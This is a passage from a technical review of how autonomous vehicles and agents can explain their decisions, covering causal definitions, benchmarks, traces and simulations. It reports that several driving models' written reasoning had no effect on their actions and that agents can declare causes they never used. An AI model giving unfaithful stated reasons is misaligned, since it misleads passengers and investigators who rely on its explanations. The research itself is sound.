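Their example is a Dutch auction, in which the price falls step by step and the first bidder wins. Bidder 2 bids at the second step, and Bidder 1 bids at the third and loses. Bidder 1 lost because they didn't bid at the first or second step. (A bid at the second step would have tied, and the system might then have chosen Bidder 1.) Whether Bidder 1 can know this depends on the design:

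| Design | What Bidder 1 can see | Does Bidder 1 know the cause? |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | Their own bids and results, and when the auction is open | No. Bidder 2 might have bid at the first step, and then only a bid at that step could have helped. |
| Public | Everyone's bids as well | Yes, but nobody's bids are private. |
| Explainable | The same as in the blind auction, plus a signal when the first bid arrives | Yes, without seeing who made the bid. |

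The same logic can express privacy requirements, so engineers can check that an explanation doesn't reveal too much. Finkbeiner and colleagues give the example of a job applicant who is rejected for asking for too much money. If the applicant then sees a similar application succeed, they can infer something about the other person's salary.

For the junction, an engineer would need a version of the requirement that covers the actions of the light and the car ahead, since the passenger did nothing to stop the car. Suppose the car's program stops it if the light is red or there is a stationary car ahead (S = R ∨ C). When the light is red, the display shows only "red light", whether or not there is also a stationary car ahead. The passenger can't tell whether the stop had one sufficient cause or two. Finkbeiner and colleagues define the cause by what would have to change to prevent the effect.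 In the first case, only the light would have to change, but in the second, both the light and the car ahead would. The display would therefore fail the check, even though everything it showed was true.

This guarantee is unusual because it covers every run of the system, including runs that nobody has tested. But it applies to a model with a finite number of states. The prototype can check systems with up to several thousand states, and Finkbeiner and colleagues tested it on games and an auction. A neural network that drives from camera images is far larger. The definition of knowledge also assumes that people, unlike real passengers, remember everything they have seen and draw every valid conclusion from it.

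### Reasons written in free text

Many recent driving models write out their reasoning in ordinary language and predict a trajectory, the path the car will follow. This design does not guarantee that the text describes the cause of the trajectory. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten of these models and three general-purpose models that accept images and text.

The benchmark has 7,285 questions about 850 real driving scenes from Boston and Singapore. It sorts what is visible into three groups. If a car is driving through a junction, for example, the green light is "active" because it affects what the car is doing now. A pedestrian waiting at the kerb is "dormant" because they would matter if they stepped into the road. A parked car off to the side is a "distractor". The questions test whether models can tell these groups apart and predict what would happen if something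 changed.

| Model | Type | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Reason-2 | General-purpose | 70.6% |
| ImpromptuVLA-7B | Driving | 69.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | General-purpose | 66.0% |
| Average of all 13 | – | 52.5% |
| Random guessing | – | 45.8% |
| Alpamayo-1.5-10B | Driving | 36.9% |
| Omnidrive (lowest) | Driving | 24.1% |

Four models scored below random guessing, but they may not reason worse than chance, because Chembu and colleagues marked an answer wrong whenever their software couldn't read it. All the models are fairly small, with around 8 billion parameters, so larger ones may do better.

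Correct answers didn't always come with good reasoning. Two language models graded the written reasoning from 0 to 2, and the driving model Orion averaged only 0.19 despite answering 57.3% of the questions correctly. Every model was weakest at recognising the conditions its answer depended on.

Training a model to drive seems to make it worse at these questions. Chembu and colleagues compared four driving models, each with a general-purpose model built on the same language model. The driving models scored 2.3 to 33.7 percentage points lower. Chembu and colleagues attribute the variation in this gap to what the training rewarded, which is plausible, but four pairs are too few to rule out other explanations.

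The benchmark's definition of a cause works poorly at the junction. Something is active if removing it would change the car's speed, acceleration or heading, which is a "but for" test. Taken literally, this means that neither the red light nor the other, stationary car is active if either one alone would keep the car stopped. A model that answered "the red light" would then be marked wrong. In practice, a language model drafted the labels using decision trees and people reviewed every scene, so the labels may not follow the definition so strictly. The reviewers corrected 46% of the drafts, mostly by changing what counted as a cause. A later check of 365 questions found errors in only 0.8%.

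Chembu and colleagues also found almost no correlation between how well a model answered the questions and how accurately it predicted the car's path (r = −0.1). They conclude that language and driving are separate in these models. This is weak evidence, because with only 13 models the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5. The correlation also compares different models, whereas a passenger needs to know whether one model's stated reason matches its decision.

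In a smaller but more direct test, Chembu and colleagues took a single scene and replaced the models' written reasoning with texts that called for incompatible actions. Alpamayo-1.5's predicted path didn't change, and neither did OpenREAD's as long as the model had the camera images. In this scene, the written reasons had no effect on the predicted paths. The original reasons might still have been accurate, if the same internal calculation had produced both the reasons and the path, but nothing in the text would show this. One scene isn't enough to tell how common the problem is, but the method is good and worth repeating on thousands of scenes.

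### A network that has to act on its stated concepts

Motional, a self-driving car company, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology have tried to build the link between reason and action into the network itself. Their method, the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net), was published in *Nature* in September 2026. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues presented an earlier version in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (2024).

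CW-Net sits in the middle of the neural network that plans the car's path. It turns the network's internal summary of the scene into named concepts, such as "close to cyclist", which the last part of the network has to use to choose the path. In *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026), one of the researchers calls the explanations "causally faithful" for this reason, and contrasts them with natural-language explanations that are easy to understand but may be inaccurate.

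The claim is justified in one important respect. If the decision depends only on the concepts, it can change only when they do, so a program can test which of them made a difference. No such test is possible when the text and the path come from separate parts of a model. The guarantee applies to the network with CW-Net installed. The researchers trained this network to imitate the original planner, and Tomov reports that its driving performance differs by less than 1%. But it would be another surrogate if it were used to explain the original planner.

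A concept can also have a misleading name. Kenny and colleagues report an F1 score of 0.31 for the concepts. Precision was 23%, so when CW-Net detected a concept, it was usually absent according to the labels. The concept "approaching stopped vehicle" may therefore be the real cause of a decision to brake even when there is no stopped vehicle, or when the network has responded to something else that its designers never named.

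In a road test, the car kept stopping near a traffic cone, and the safety driver assumed the cone was the reason. The researchers removed the cone and the car still stopped. CW-Net's display showed "approaching stopped vehicle", although there was no vehicle. Removing the cone didn't by itself rule it out as a cause, because the car could have had two reasons to stop, each sufficient on its own, as at the junction. The display provided the missing evidence by showing what else the network was responding to.

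The explanations also seem to help people predict what the car will do. MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* reports that the explanations significantly improved predictions in an online study. The study had 120 participants, according to Kenny and colleagues.

In another test, the car repeatedly stopped for a cyclist, and the safety driver assumed the planner was responding to the cyclist. CW-Net's display suggested otherwise, and the driver became more cautious. Later analysis showed that the planner had chosen a path that would have hit the cyclist, and a separate emergency system had braked. The display was right about the planner but couldn't give the cause of the stop, because the emergency system was outside the network that CW-Net explains.

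## How complete the record and the explanation must be

CW-Net's display was correct about the planner but did not fully explain why the car stopped for the cyclist. "Complete" can describe a record that contains every event that mattered, a program that can answer any question about the agent's decisions, even one its designers didn't expect, or an answer that names every cause. A car might record everything and still have no way to answer "Why didn't you turn off?", or it might name every cause in its record when the record lacks the decisive event.

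### Building a trace from two operations

Foldvik calls the event trees from the introduction "causal-temporal event graphs". The model, published in April 2026, is for agents that call other agents ("subagents") to do part of their work. Besides its parent and timestamp, each event has a type, such as "observation" or "action", from a fixed list. An event must be later than its parent, but events with the same parent can be simultaneous.

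An agent can extend its trace by adding new events under an existing one. It can also call a subagent, wait for it to finish and attach the subagent's whole trace under an existing event, as long as the attached trace starts later than that event.

Suppose a car's planner calls a perception agent at the junction:

| Event | Agent | Type | Time | Parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Car approaches the junction | Planner | Observation | 0.0 s | None |
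| 2. Scan starts | Perception | Action | 0.1 s | 1 |
| 3. Camera detects a red light | Perception | Observation | 0.2 s | 2 |
| 4. Radar detects a stationary car | Perception | Observation | 0.2 s | 2 |
| 5. Car brakes | Planner | Action | 0.3 s | 3 |

The planner's trace begins with event 1. The perception agent starts its own trace with event 2 and adds events 3 and 4 beneath it. The planner then attaches this trace under event 1, which the rule permits because 0.0 is less than 0.1. Finally, the planner adds event 5 under event 3.

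Foldvik proves that any trace built from a single starting event by these two operations is well formed. The proof shows that each operation keeps a trace well formed. A new event gets exactly one parent, which is already in the tree and has an earlier timestamp. When an agent attaches a subagent's trace, only the first event of that trace gains a parent and the events below it don't change, so the combined trace is well formed if both traces were.

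This is useful for engineers because each agent can build its own trace without a central coordinator, and a database can store the result with one row per event. If the system crashes, the partial trace is still well formed. But the form of a trace therefore can't show whether anything is missing. Without event 4, the trace above would still pass every check, and an investigator would never learn about the stationary car.

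A program can protect the events that the agent did record by computing a Merkle hash, a short fingerprint that depends on the whole tree. Anyone who kept the original fingerprint could then detect a later change. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 71 works on tracing agents that run on language models and found that they rarely report such protection. The protection matters most after an accident, when the company that holds the record may have a reason to alter it.

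### Events with more than one cause

Suppose the planner brakes gently for a red light or a stationary car, but brakes hard if it detects both. The hard braking has two joint causes, but the trace can place it under only one of them, event 3 or event 4. A reader who sees it under event 3 will wrongly conclude that the car brakes hard at every red light.

Adding an event such as "both conditions hold" doesn't help, because that event also needs a single parent. Placing the braking under event 2 keeps the link to the scan but no longer shows which of the scan's results mattered. Engineers could record the other cause in the data stored with event 5, but the theorem wouldn't cover that link.

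Foldvik imposes the restriction because an agent often can't tell which event inside a subagent's work influenced its next step unless it inspects how the subagent reached its result. This is a good reason not to make agents guess, but a weaker reason to stop an agent from recording two causes when it knows both. Foldvik leaves traces with several parents to future work.

Software engineers have met the same problem in ordinary tracing, where each timed step has at most one parent. Packt's *Correlating spans with links* gives the example of a program that combines temperature readings from several sensors. The program's step can have a "link" to each sensor's trace, much like having several parents. However, a link doesn't specify how the steps are related, so it can't show that one caused the other.

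*AgentTrace* (2026) replaces the tree with a graph in which an event can have several parents. It draws arrows between consecutive actions by the same agent, from sent messages to received ones, and from actions that produce data to actions that use it. The aim is to find the earliest decision whose correction would have prevented an error. The arrows between consecutive actions are risky, because if the car played a chime just before braking, the graph would link the chime to the braking. Wang and colleagues also use a graph, but they record the order of events only in timestamps and don't link two events just because one followed the other. That seems safer for explanations, since readers are more likely to question a missing arrow than a false one.

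### What a recorded link is worth

The planner placed event 5 under the red light, but the light need not have been what made it brake. Wang and colleagues distinguish links by how they came to exist:

| Origin | Example at the junction | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumented | The software logs that the planner read the camera's report. | The planner had the information. |
| Inferred | Someone reruns the planner with a green light, and it doesn't brake. | The light made a difference. |
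| Declared | The agent reports that it braked for the light. | The agent gave this reason. |

They consider declared links the weakest, because an agent can cite something it didn't use or act on something it never mentions. Some parent links in Foldvik's trees are stronger, because the software is built so that one event automatically triggers the next, and the log therefore establishes the link. But if a language model chooses the parent, the link is only the model's own account, even though it looks like evidence.

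Instrumented links can still rule out causes. The behaviour tree in the introduction never checks the road when the light is red, so a full log of what it read would show, without a rerun, that the stationary car played no part in its decision.

### Questions that nobody foresaw

Even a perfect record needs a program that can answer questions from it. *Towards Self-Explainable Cyber-Physical Systems* (Blumreiter, Greenyer et al., 2019) proposed an early framework for such programs. In this framework, the program monitors the system, decides whether something needs explaining, builds an explanation from a model and puts it into a form that suits the listener.

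In one example, a car has to stop before roadworks although the road looks clear. The model can be a tree that engineers write by hand. Its root is the event "vehicle stops", and each branch has a possible reason, a condition to check and a sentence to say. A car is coming through the narrow section from the other side and an emergency vehicle has registered to pass, so two conditions hold and the program gives both reasons.

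Engineers can add a tree like this to a finished system with few or no changes to the system. But they have to know in advance which events can happen and why. Blumreiter and colleagues give the example of a car that makes an emergency manoeuvre in sudden extreme weather. If the tree doesn't cover this case, the car can't explain the manoeuvre at the time. Experts or a learning algorithm can add the explanation afterwards. This is too late for the passenger, though it may be soon enough for an investigator.

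A hand-written tree can also miss an unforeseen cause when a foreseen condition is true at the same time. In the earlier example of the faulty radar, the tree would give the red light as the reason, just as the surrogate did, because it checks only whether a condition is true, not whether that condition made a difference to the decision.

Blumreiter and colleagues also sketch a more flexible method that uses executable rules for how the car and the roadworks controller interact. If the driver asks why there is a priority vehicle, the program searches past states for the event that made this true, the emergency vehicle's registration. It could also run the rules forward to estimate when the driver may pass. Love and colleagues' search is more flexible still, since it reruns the robot's control program and needs no list of questions. Engineers still have to foresee which parts of the world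 the program might respond to.

### Explaining what didn't happen

Blumreiter and colleagues left open how to explain why an expected event didn't occur. A record has no entry for such an event, and the number of things that didn't happen is practically unlimited.

Database researchers have a similar problem when a user asks why a result is missing. *Efficiently Computing Provenance Graphs for Queries with Negation* (2017) explains a missing result by the rules that failed to produce it. An earlier approach built a graph of every result and every missing result, which took a lot of computation, and most of the graph was irrelevant to the user's question. The 2017 method uses the question to compute only the relevant part. For an agent, this suggests recording failed checks as well as the actions that followed, and working out the explanation only when someone asks for it. If the car logged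 that its check for a green light had failed, a program could explain why the car didn't drive on.

*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) instead compares the situation with cases in which the event did happen. In its example, someone asks why agents 2 and 4 don't complete task C when only task A is finished. The answer is that task B may have to be finished too. This is uncertain because the records don't always settle the order of tasks. The approach needs examples in which the event happened, so it couldn't explain why a car has never done something.

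### "Minimally complete" answers

A program that finds every cause still has to decide how many to mention. Omeiza's importance threshold and Winikoff's use of the foil are two ways to shorten an answer. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) proposed another for agents that learn by trial and error.

One causal model links each action to its effects on the world, up to an effect that earns a reward. A "complete" explanation of an action gives this whole chain, while a "minimally complete" one gives only the first and last links, so that the listener learns the immediate reason and the goal.

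They tested their explanations on 120 people who watched an agent play the strategy game StarCraft II and then predicted its next actions. There were 30 people in each group:

| Explanation | Average score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Causal | 10.90 |
| Causal, with more detailed actions | 10.20 |
| Relevant variables only | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

The simpler causal explanations led to significantly better predictions than no explanation did (p = 0.006), which is stronger evidence for causal answers than the driving studies provided. Predictions made with the detailed explanations didn't differ significantly from those made with the simpler ones or with no explanation.

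The follow-up, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), acknowledges a different weakness in these explanations. They came from a model of the game, so they gave reasons why an action was a good idea, not why the agent chose it. The follow-up therefore trains a decision tree to imitate the agent and redefines a "minimally complete" explanation as the variables that are on both the decision path and the action's causal chain, plus the goal.

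Suppose the agent builds a supply depot, which allows it to have a larger army:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Variables on the decision path | Number of army units (4), number of barracks (1) |
| Causal chain of the action | Supply depots → army units → enemy units and buildings destroyed |
| Variables on both | Number of army units |
| Goal | Destroy more enemy units and buildings |

The answer is that the agent has four army units and its goal is to destroy more of the enemy's units and buildings. The program leaves out the barracks because building a supply depot doesn't affect them.

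The causal chain runs from the action to its effects, but someone who asks "why?" often wants to know what led to the action. In another of the paper's examples, reducing the number of barracks from 3 to just under 2 changes the decision tree's output from building a supply depot to building barracks. So the number of barracks can determine the choice, even though the filter treats it as irrelevant.

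The filter could remove the most important reason for a driving decision. Suppose a car stops at a red light, and its decision path tests both the light and the gap to the car ahead. Stopping affects the gap but not the light, so the answer would mention the gap and leave out the red light. It would be misleading to call this short answer complete.

### How well the imitation worked

The follow-up measured how often each model predicted the agent's next action in six standard test problems. The small decision tree had only as many leaves as the agent had actions:

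| Problem | Best version of the 2019 model | Small decision tree | Unlimited decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 86.0% | 96.8% | 97.1% |
| Driving up a hill | 69.7% | 88.7% | 86.8% |
| Taxi | 74.2% | 82.4% | 86.2% |
| Landing on the moon | 72.1% | 72.8% | 72.9% |
| Two-legged walking | 56.9% | 68.0% | 69.3% |
| StarCraft II | 94.7% | 97.4% | 86.0% |

The small tree was better than the 2019 model on every problem and usually close to the unlimited tree, so a short decision path needn't make the imitation much worse. But the predictions came from the tree before the filter removed anything, so the results don't show whether the filter keeps the right reasons.

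The follow-up's program also predicts a later action that the current one makes possible and adds it to the explanation, as in "train marines to enable an attack". It does this because people who explained the agent's behaviour in their own words in an earlier exercise had often mentioned what it would do next. In a test with 90 people, the addition helped most when participants had to cooperate with the agent. They chose the right action 81% of the time, compared with 50% for the 2019 explanations. The two kinds of explanation didn't differ significantly in the other two scenarios. A slightly longer explanation can evidently be worthwhile if the addition helps people decide what to do.

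### Learning the causal graph

Both versions needed people to draw the causal graph by hand, and later researchers have tried to remove that step. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (2023) learns the graph from the agent's experience. It keeps explanations short by dropping any link whose influence on the result is below a threshold.

Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026), in *CausalXRL*, object that discovering the graph this way takes too long when there are many variables. They also point out that explanations tied to single actions can be obvious. For example, anyone watching a strategy game can see that attacking units destroy the enemy's base. Their method looks for causal links between broader features, such as the number of units of each type, and needs far fewer calculations.

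Experts still choose those features, however, and the method assumes that the features include every relevant variable. If the record lacks one, the answer may leave out a true cause. If the missing variable influences two others, the program may also report a causal link between them that doesn't exist.

### One record for passengers and investigators

How much an answer must include depends on what the listener wants to do with it. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* defines a sufficient explanation as a smallest set of conditions that is enough to produce a failure, and a necessary explanation as a smallest set whose removal prevents it. If the car stops for either a red light or a stationary car, and both are present, the explanations are:

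| Purpose | Kind of explanation | Complete answers |
|---|---|---|
| Make the car stop again | Sufficient | The red light; or the stationary car |
| Get the car moving | Necessary | The red light and the stationary car together |

A passenger who wants to know when a stopped car will move sometimes needs to know more of the causes of the stop than an engineer who wants to reproduce it.

In general, though, investigators need much more information. In *XABPs*, Fettke, Fournier and colleagues (2025) set out what different people need from automated business processes. A customer whose loan application fails needs a simple explanation of the outcome, while an auditor needs a full trail of events, a log of the rules applied and a list of exceptions. This is a proposal rather than a study result, but an accident investigator would probably want much the same as the auditor.

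Shortening an answer doesn't require a separate record. Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues (2018), in *Explainable Autonomy*, used one hand-built tree to explain the behaviour of underwater vehicles at two levels of detail. Brief answers came from the upper part of the tree, and detailed ones from its leaves. They tested three styles on 21 people who worked with software for such vehicles, and asked them to rate how much the explanations had improved their understanding:

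| Style | Average rating out of 7 |
|---|---|
| Several brief reasons | 5.86 |
| Several detailed reasons | 5.31 |
| One detailed reason | 5.00 |

Explanations that gave several brief reasons did significantly better than either alternative. Even experts may therefore prefer a summary while watching a mission, although they would need the details after an accident. The result is tentative, because each group had only seven people and the study did not test what they had learned, but it suggests that reducing the detail may be better than reducing the number of reasons.

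One record can probably serve both passengers and investigators if it is detailed enough for the investigators. A program can omit details from an answer, but it can't restore events that the car never stored. The record would have to include failed checks and allow an event to have several causes, which rules out a tree where each event has only one parent. It would also need a way to turn detailed events into simpler ones, as in Yan and colleagues' three levels. Foldvik's event types don't provide this, because Foldvik deliberately defined no relations between them.

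The car should also record each explanation it gives as a separate event. If it tells a passenger that it stopped for the light, an investigator can later compare that statement with what the planner read and did. If a separate program composed answers for passengers without using the main record, this comparison would be harder, and the program's mistakes might go unnoticed for years.

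## How to explain decisions made under uncertainty

In most of the junction examples so far, the colour of the light and the result of driving on are known. A real car has to decide under uncertainty about what its sensors have detected, what other drivers will do and sometimes how well its brakes will work. The simplest way to include this uncertainty in an explanation is to attach a confidence score.

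### A score for each explanation

Omeiza's later algorithms take their score from the leaf at the end of the decision path. The leaf contains all the training scenes that passed the same tests, and its entropy measures how mixed the actions in those scenes were:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of scenes in which the driver took action i. For a leaf with 8 stops and 2 moves,

H = −(0.8 × log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.2) = 0.26 + 0.46 = 0.72

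Low entropy is meant to indicate high confidence. A leaf that contains only stops has an entropy of 0, and one split evenly between two actions has an entropy of 1. In the London test, entropy ranged from 0 to 1.46, with a median of 0.95, so a typical leaf was nearly as mixed as an even two-way split.

If the score is useful, confident predictions should come with better explanations. Omeiza compared the factual explanations with reference explanations based on the annotators' labels. The measure was BLEU-4, which scores the overlap between two texts in sequences of up to four words, from 0 to 1:

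| Action | Confident (H ≤ 0.95) | Less confident (H > 0.95) |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0.648 | 0.561 |
| Move | 0.537 | 0.693 |
| Right lane change | 0.594 | 0.348 |
| Left lane change | 0.498 | 0.568 |

The more confident explanations were better for stops and right lane changes, but worse for moves and left lane changes. ROUGE-W, a second measure of overlap, showed the same pattern. Omeiza concludes that similarity seems to rise slightly as entropy falls. The confident explanations do have a higher simple average over the four actions, 0.57 against 0.54, but only because of the right lane changes. Without those, they average 0.56, and the less confident explanations average 0.61.

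The entropy score did identify one bad explanation. Among the four published examples, it was highest for the one in which the model misclassified a lane change to the right as driving straight on.

However, there are several reasons not to rely on this score. A leaf with a single training scene has an entropy of 0, although one scene is very little evidence. With a random forest, the score comes only from the selected tree, so it doesn't reflect any disagreement among the others. The score also measures certainty about the predicted action, not the reason for it, so a model can predict with high certainty that the car will stop but give the wrong cause. The test also has a weakness, because "the light is green" and "the light is not green" overlap heavily but mean opposite things.

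In Omeiza's design for an explainable car, the perception system also passes on how uncertain it is about each object. The entropy score doesn't include this uncertainty, so a car that had probably misidentified a pedestrian could still give a "confident" explanation.

### Probabilities on the branches

An event tree can also represent uncertainty directly, with a probability on each branch. This is called a probability tree, and the statistician Glenn Shafer built a theory of causation on it in the 1990s. Each node is labelled with what becomes true there, such as "the light is red", and the probabilities of the branches leaving a node add up to 1. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of that sequence of events.

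Suppose that the car ahead has broken down 10% of the time and the light is red 60% of the time. The car ahead stands still if it has broken down or the light is red, and the self-driving car stops if the light is red or the car ahead is stationary:

```
Has the car ahead broken down?
├─ yes (0.1) → What colour is the light?
│   ├─ red (0.6)   → car ahead stationary → we stop   0.06
│   └─ green (0.4) → car ahead stationary → we stop   0.04
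└─ no (0.9) → What colour is the light?
    ├─ red (0.6)   → car ahead stationary → we stop   0.54
    └─ green (0.4) → car ahead moving     → we go     0.36
```

Ortega and colleagues give algorithms for three operations on such trees. Each algorithm first finds the nodes where the event in question becomes true or false.

Conditioning updates the tree when someone learns something. For example, when a passenger with closed eyes feels the car stop, the program removes the last path, which ends with the car going, and rescales the probabilities of the other three so that they add up to 1. The probability of a breakdown rises from 0.10 to 0.10 / 0.64, or about 0.16.

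An intervention changes the tree only from the point where the event is decided. If someone forces the light to be green, the program sets the probability of each green branch to 1 and leaves the probability of a breakdown at 0.1, so the car stops with a probability of 0.1.

Observing an event and causing it can have different effects on the probability of other events. If a passenger sees the car ahead moving, the light must be green, so the probability that the passenger's car stops is 0. If a tow truck pulls the car ahead away, the light is still red 60% of the time, so the probability of stopping is 0.6. A program that treated these two cases the same way would wrongly predict that towing the car away would get traffic moving.

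A counterfactual combines conditioning and intervention. To answer "Would we have stopped if the light had been green?", the program takes the part above the light from the conditioned tree and the part below it from the tree with the intervention. If the passenger knows only that the car stopped, the probability that it would still have stopped is 0.16, so the car would probably have driven on. If the record shows that the car ahead had broken down, the probability is 1.

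The order of the nodes affects this result. If an engineer had placed the breakdown below the light, the algorithm would resample the breakdown and return 0.1, even with a record that it happened. The engineer therefore has to place nodes that should stay fixed above the node being changed in the question.

Probability trees can represent some situations that an ordinary causal graph can't. For example, when two cars approach a narrow bridge, whichever arrives first makes the other wait, so the direction of causation differs between branches. The drawback is that trees repeat information. Even the small tree above includes the light's probabilities twice.

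*CP-logic* (2009) describes a language for writing probabilistic causal laws that generate a tree of events, so engineers needn't draw every branch by hand. In its example, John's rock breaks a window with a probability of 0.6, Mary's does so with a probability of 0.8, and Mary decides to throw half the time. If both throw, the window breaks with a probability of 1 − 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.92.

### Sampling what might have happened

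City traffic has far too many possible futures for a complete tree, but a program can sample them. Gyevnar and colleagues do this with CEMA (Causal Explanations in Multi-Agent systems), the program whose explanations people rated about as highly as human-written ones. It relies on a traffic simulator and works as follows:

1. It rolls the recorded scene back to a moment before the action in question.
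2. It simulates the scene from there many times, 100 in the main tests. The other drivers' goals and routes vary from run to run according to their estimated probabilities.
3. It notes whether the self-driving car performed the action in each run.
4. It compares the runs that contain the action with those that don't.

CEMA makes this comparison in two ways. To find a purpose, it uses the planner's rewards, which cover travel time, collisions, acceleration and reaching the destination. For each one it calculates

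average reward in runs with the action − average reward in runs without it

and reports the component with the largest difference. These purposes have a better claim to be causes than the intentions in a policy graph, because the planner uses the rewards to choose its actions.

To find a mechanism, CEMA describes each run by what the vehicles did, such as slowing down or changing lane. It then fits a logistic regression, a simple statistical model that gives each of these features a weight according to how well it predicts the action. It handles the time before the action begins separately from the time after. Otherwise a vehicle that cut in at high speed and then slowed down might seem to have had no effect, because the effects of cutting in and slowing down could cancel out.

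The comparison follows a psychological theory by Quillien and Lucas, which holds that people explain an outcome by imagining situations similar to the real one and picking out whatever tends to accompany that outcome. For instance, when a drunk driver hits a tree, people are more likely to cite the drinking than the tree as the cause.

Gyevnar and colleagues tried CEMA on four simulated scenarios:

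| What happened | CEMA's explanation |
|---|---|
| Another car cut in and slowed down, so the self-driving car changed lanes. | Changing lanes saves time, because the other car is slower and will turn right. |
| The self-driving car turned right at a junction without stopping. | Stopping would have taken longer, and the other car had stopped to turn left. |
| The self-driving car entered a roundabout without waiting. | Stopping would take longer, and driving on causes no collision. |
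| The self-driving car joined a main road through a gap in a queue. | Giving way would take longer, and the car at the gap has stopped. |

These agree with explanations written by the planner's developers. CEMA also found the main causes when the researchers added irrelevant vehicles, up to a total of 20. The ranking changed little when they reduced the number of simulations or made the predictions about other drivers almost random. This is encouraging, but the tests covered only four scenarios, and CEMA used the planner's own model of traffic. The tests therefore included errors about other drivers but not errors about the car itself.

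CEMA can make the same mistake as a surrogate, because it looks for features that accompany the action. In 100 typical runs of the junction tree, the car stops in 64. A stationary car is ahead in all 64, but the light is red in only 60. Neither is present in the other 36 runs. If CEMA had a feature for the light, which the published version lacks, the regression would give more weight to the stationary car. But the behaviour tree in the introduction checks the light first, so a car driven by that tree would have stopped because of the light in 60 of the 64 runs. Separating the two causes would require simulated runs with a red light and a clear road.

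CEMA also draws unqualified conclusions from its samples, such as that a collision would not have occurred. Even if none of 100 simulations contains a collision, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, since 0.97¹⁰⁰ is about 0.05, and that rate is too high to call a manoeuvre safe.

### Letting a language model question the simulator

A program can test a suspected cause more directly by changing it and running the simulator again. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes AXIS, a system in which a language model chooses what to change. The model can add or remove a vehicle, make a vehicle behave differently, or query what a vehicle was doing. It drafts an explanation after reading each result and can then make another query, for up to ten rounds.

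In a scenario like CEMA's lane change, the self-driving car might stay in its lane when the model removes the car that cut in. Its journey might take longer when the model forces it to stay behind that car. Together, these results would support both a mechanism (the other car cutting in caused the lane change) and a purpose (changing lanes shortens the journey).

Gyevnár and colleagues compared AXIS with the same language models working without the simulator, on ten driving scenarios. Another language model, Claude 3.5, acted as the judge. It rated how correct each explanation was, from 1 to 5, and used the explanation to guess the car's goal and next action:

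| Model | Correctness, alone → AXIS | Goals guessed, alone → AXIS | Actions guessed, alone → AXIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 → 3.23 | 59% → 73% | 59% → 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 → 3.18 | 50% → 73% | 59% → 45% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.14 → 3.59 | 45% → 64% | 27% → 64% |
| o4-mini | 3.59 → 4.23 | 55% → 68% | 59% → 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 → 4.00 | 50% → 50% | 59% → 50% |

The simulator improved correctness ratings for every model. Without any explanation, the judge guessed 56% of goals and 53% of actions correctly, so explanations from a language model alone often didn't help.

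However, the comparison favours AXIS. It produces a draft in every round, and the table uses the one the judge rated highest for quality and correctness, whereas the models working alone had one attempt. The percentages are also uncertain by about ten points each way. A study in which human judges rated only the final explanations would be more convincing.

AXIS performed worst in the scenarios where uncertainty mattered most. In three scenarios, a building or another obstacle hid a vehicle. In one, a car with priority stopped for no visible reason, and the self-driving car stopped too because it inferred that something must be behind the building. The language models either missed such causes or assumed that all other vehicles were hidden. In two further scenarios, another driver behaved irrationally, and the models never tried a simulation in which someone broke the rules. The models date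 from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

### Actual causes in a Markov chain

An accident investigator may want a guarantee rather than the estimates that simulation gives. In *Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality in Stochastic Systems*, Rafieioskouei, Rogale and Bonakdarpour (2025) look for causes in a Markov chain, a system that moves from state to state with known probabilities. A Markov decision process becomes a Markov chain once the agent's policy fixes every choice.

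They use a definition by the philosopher Luke Fenton-Glynn, who extended Halpern and Pearl's work to chance events. It has two main conditions:

1. The cause can occur and the effect can follow it.
2. The effect is less likely in every comparable world without the cause. A world is comparable if certain other facts, called contingencies, are the same as in the actual world.

In their running example, a car in a valley has to reach the top of a hill. Because of noise, its first step leads to one of two states:

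| State after the first step | Chance of reaching it | Chance of then failing | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: further back, slower, accelerating | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.345 |
| B: further forward, faster, not accelerating | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.15 |

The car fails after passing through state A with probability 0.345 and without passing through A with probability 0.15. Since 0.345 is larger, A is a cause of failure.

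Comparing the products makes the result depend on how often the car reaches each state. If the car reached A only one time in ten, the products would be 0.069 and 0.27. A would then no longer count as a cause, although it would still more than double the risk. Comparing 0.69 with 0.30 would avoid this problem.

The formula in the paper also differs from the worked example. Taken literally, it uses the probability of reaching a state from which failure is still possible, which is 0.5 for both A and B. State B would then count as a cause too, because 0.5 is more than 0.345, even though reaching B is good for the car. The discrepancy matters because the paper's guarantees apply to the formula.

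Rafieioskouei and colleagues find causes by translating the problem into constraints for an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all hold together. The unknown is the set of states that make up the cause. The constraints define the two probabilities and require one to exceed the other. The method is sound and complete, meaning the constraints have a solution exactly when a cause exists under the formula. Solvers can fail on this kind of arithmetic, but theirs handled every test.

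The solver is slow on large chains, so a second algorithm merges similar states into groups. Each group has a range of failure probabilities instead of a single one. The algorithm accepts a group as a cause only if its lowest probability exceeds the highest probability without it. In the valley example, the lowest probability for the group containing A is 0.1, which is less than 0.15, so the algorithm splits the group and tries again. It then finds A with its original probability of 0.345. Rafieioskouei and colleagues prove that any cause found this way is also a cause in the full chain.

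These are the times for the largest chain in each test, using the faster of two rules for choosing which group to split:

| Test | States | Full chain | With grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
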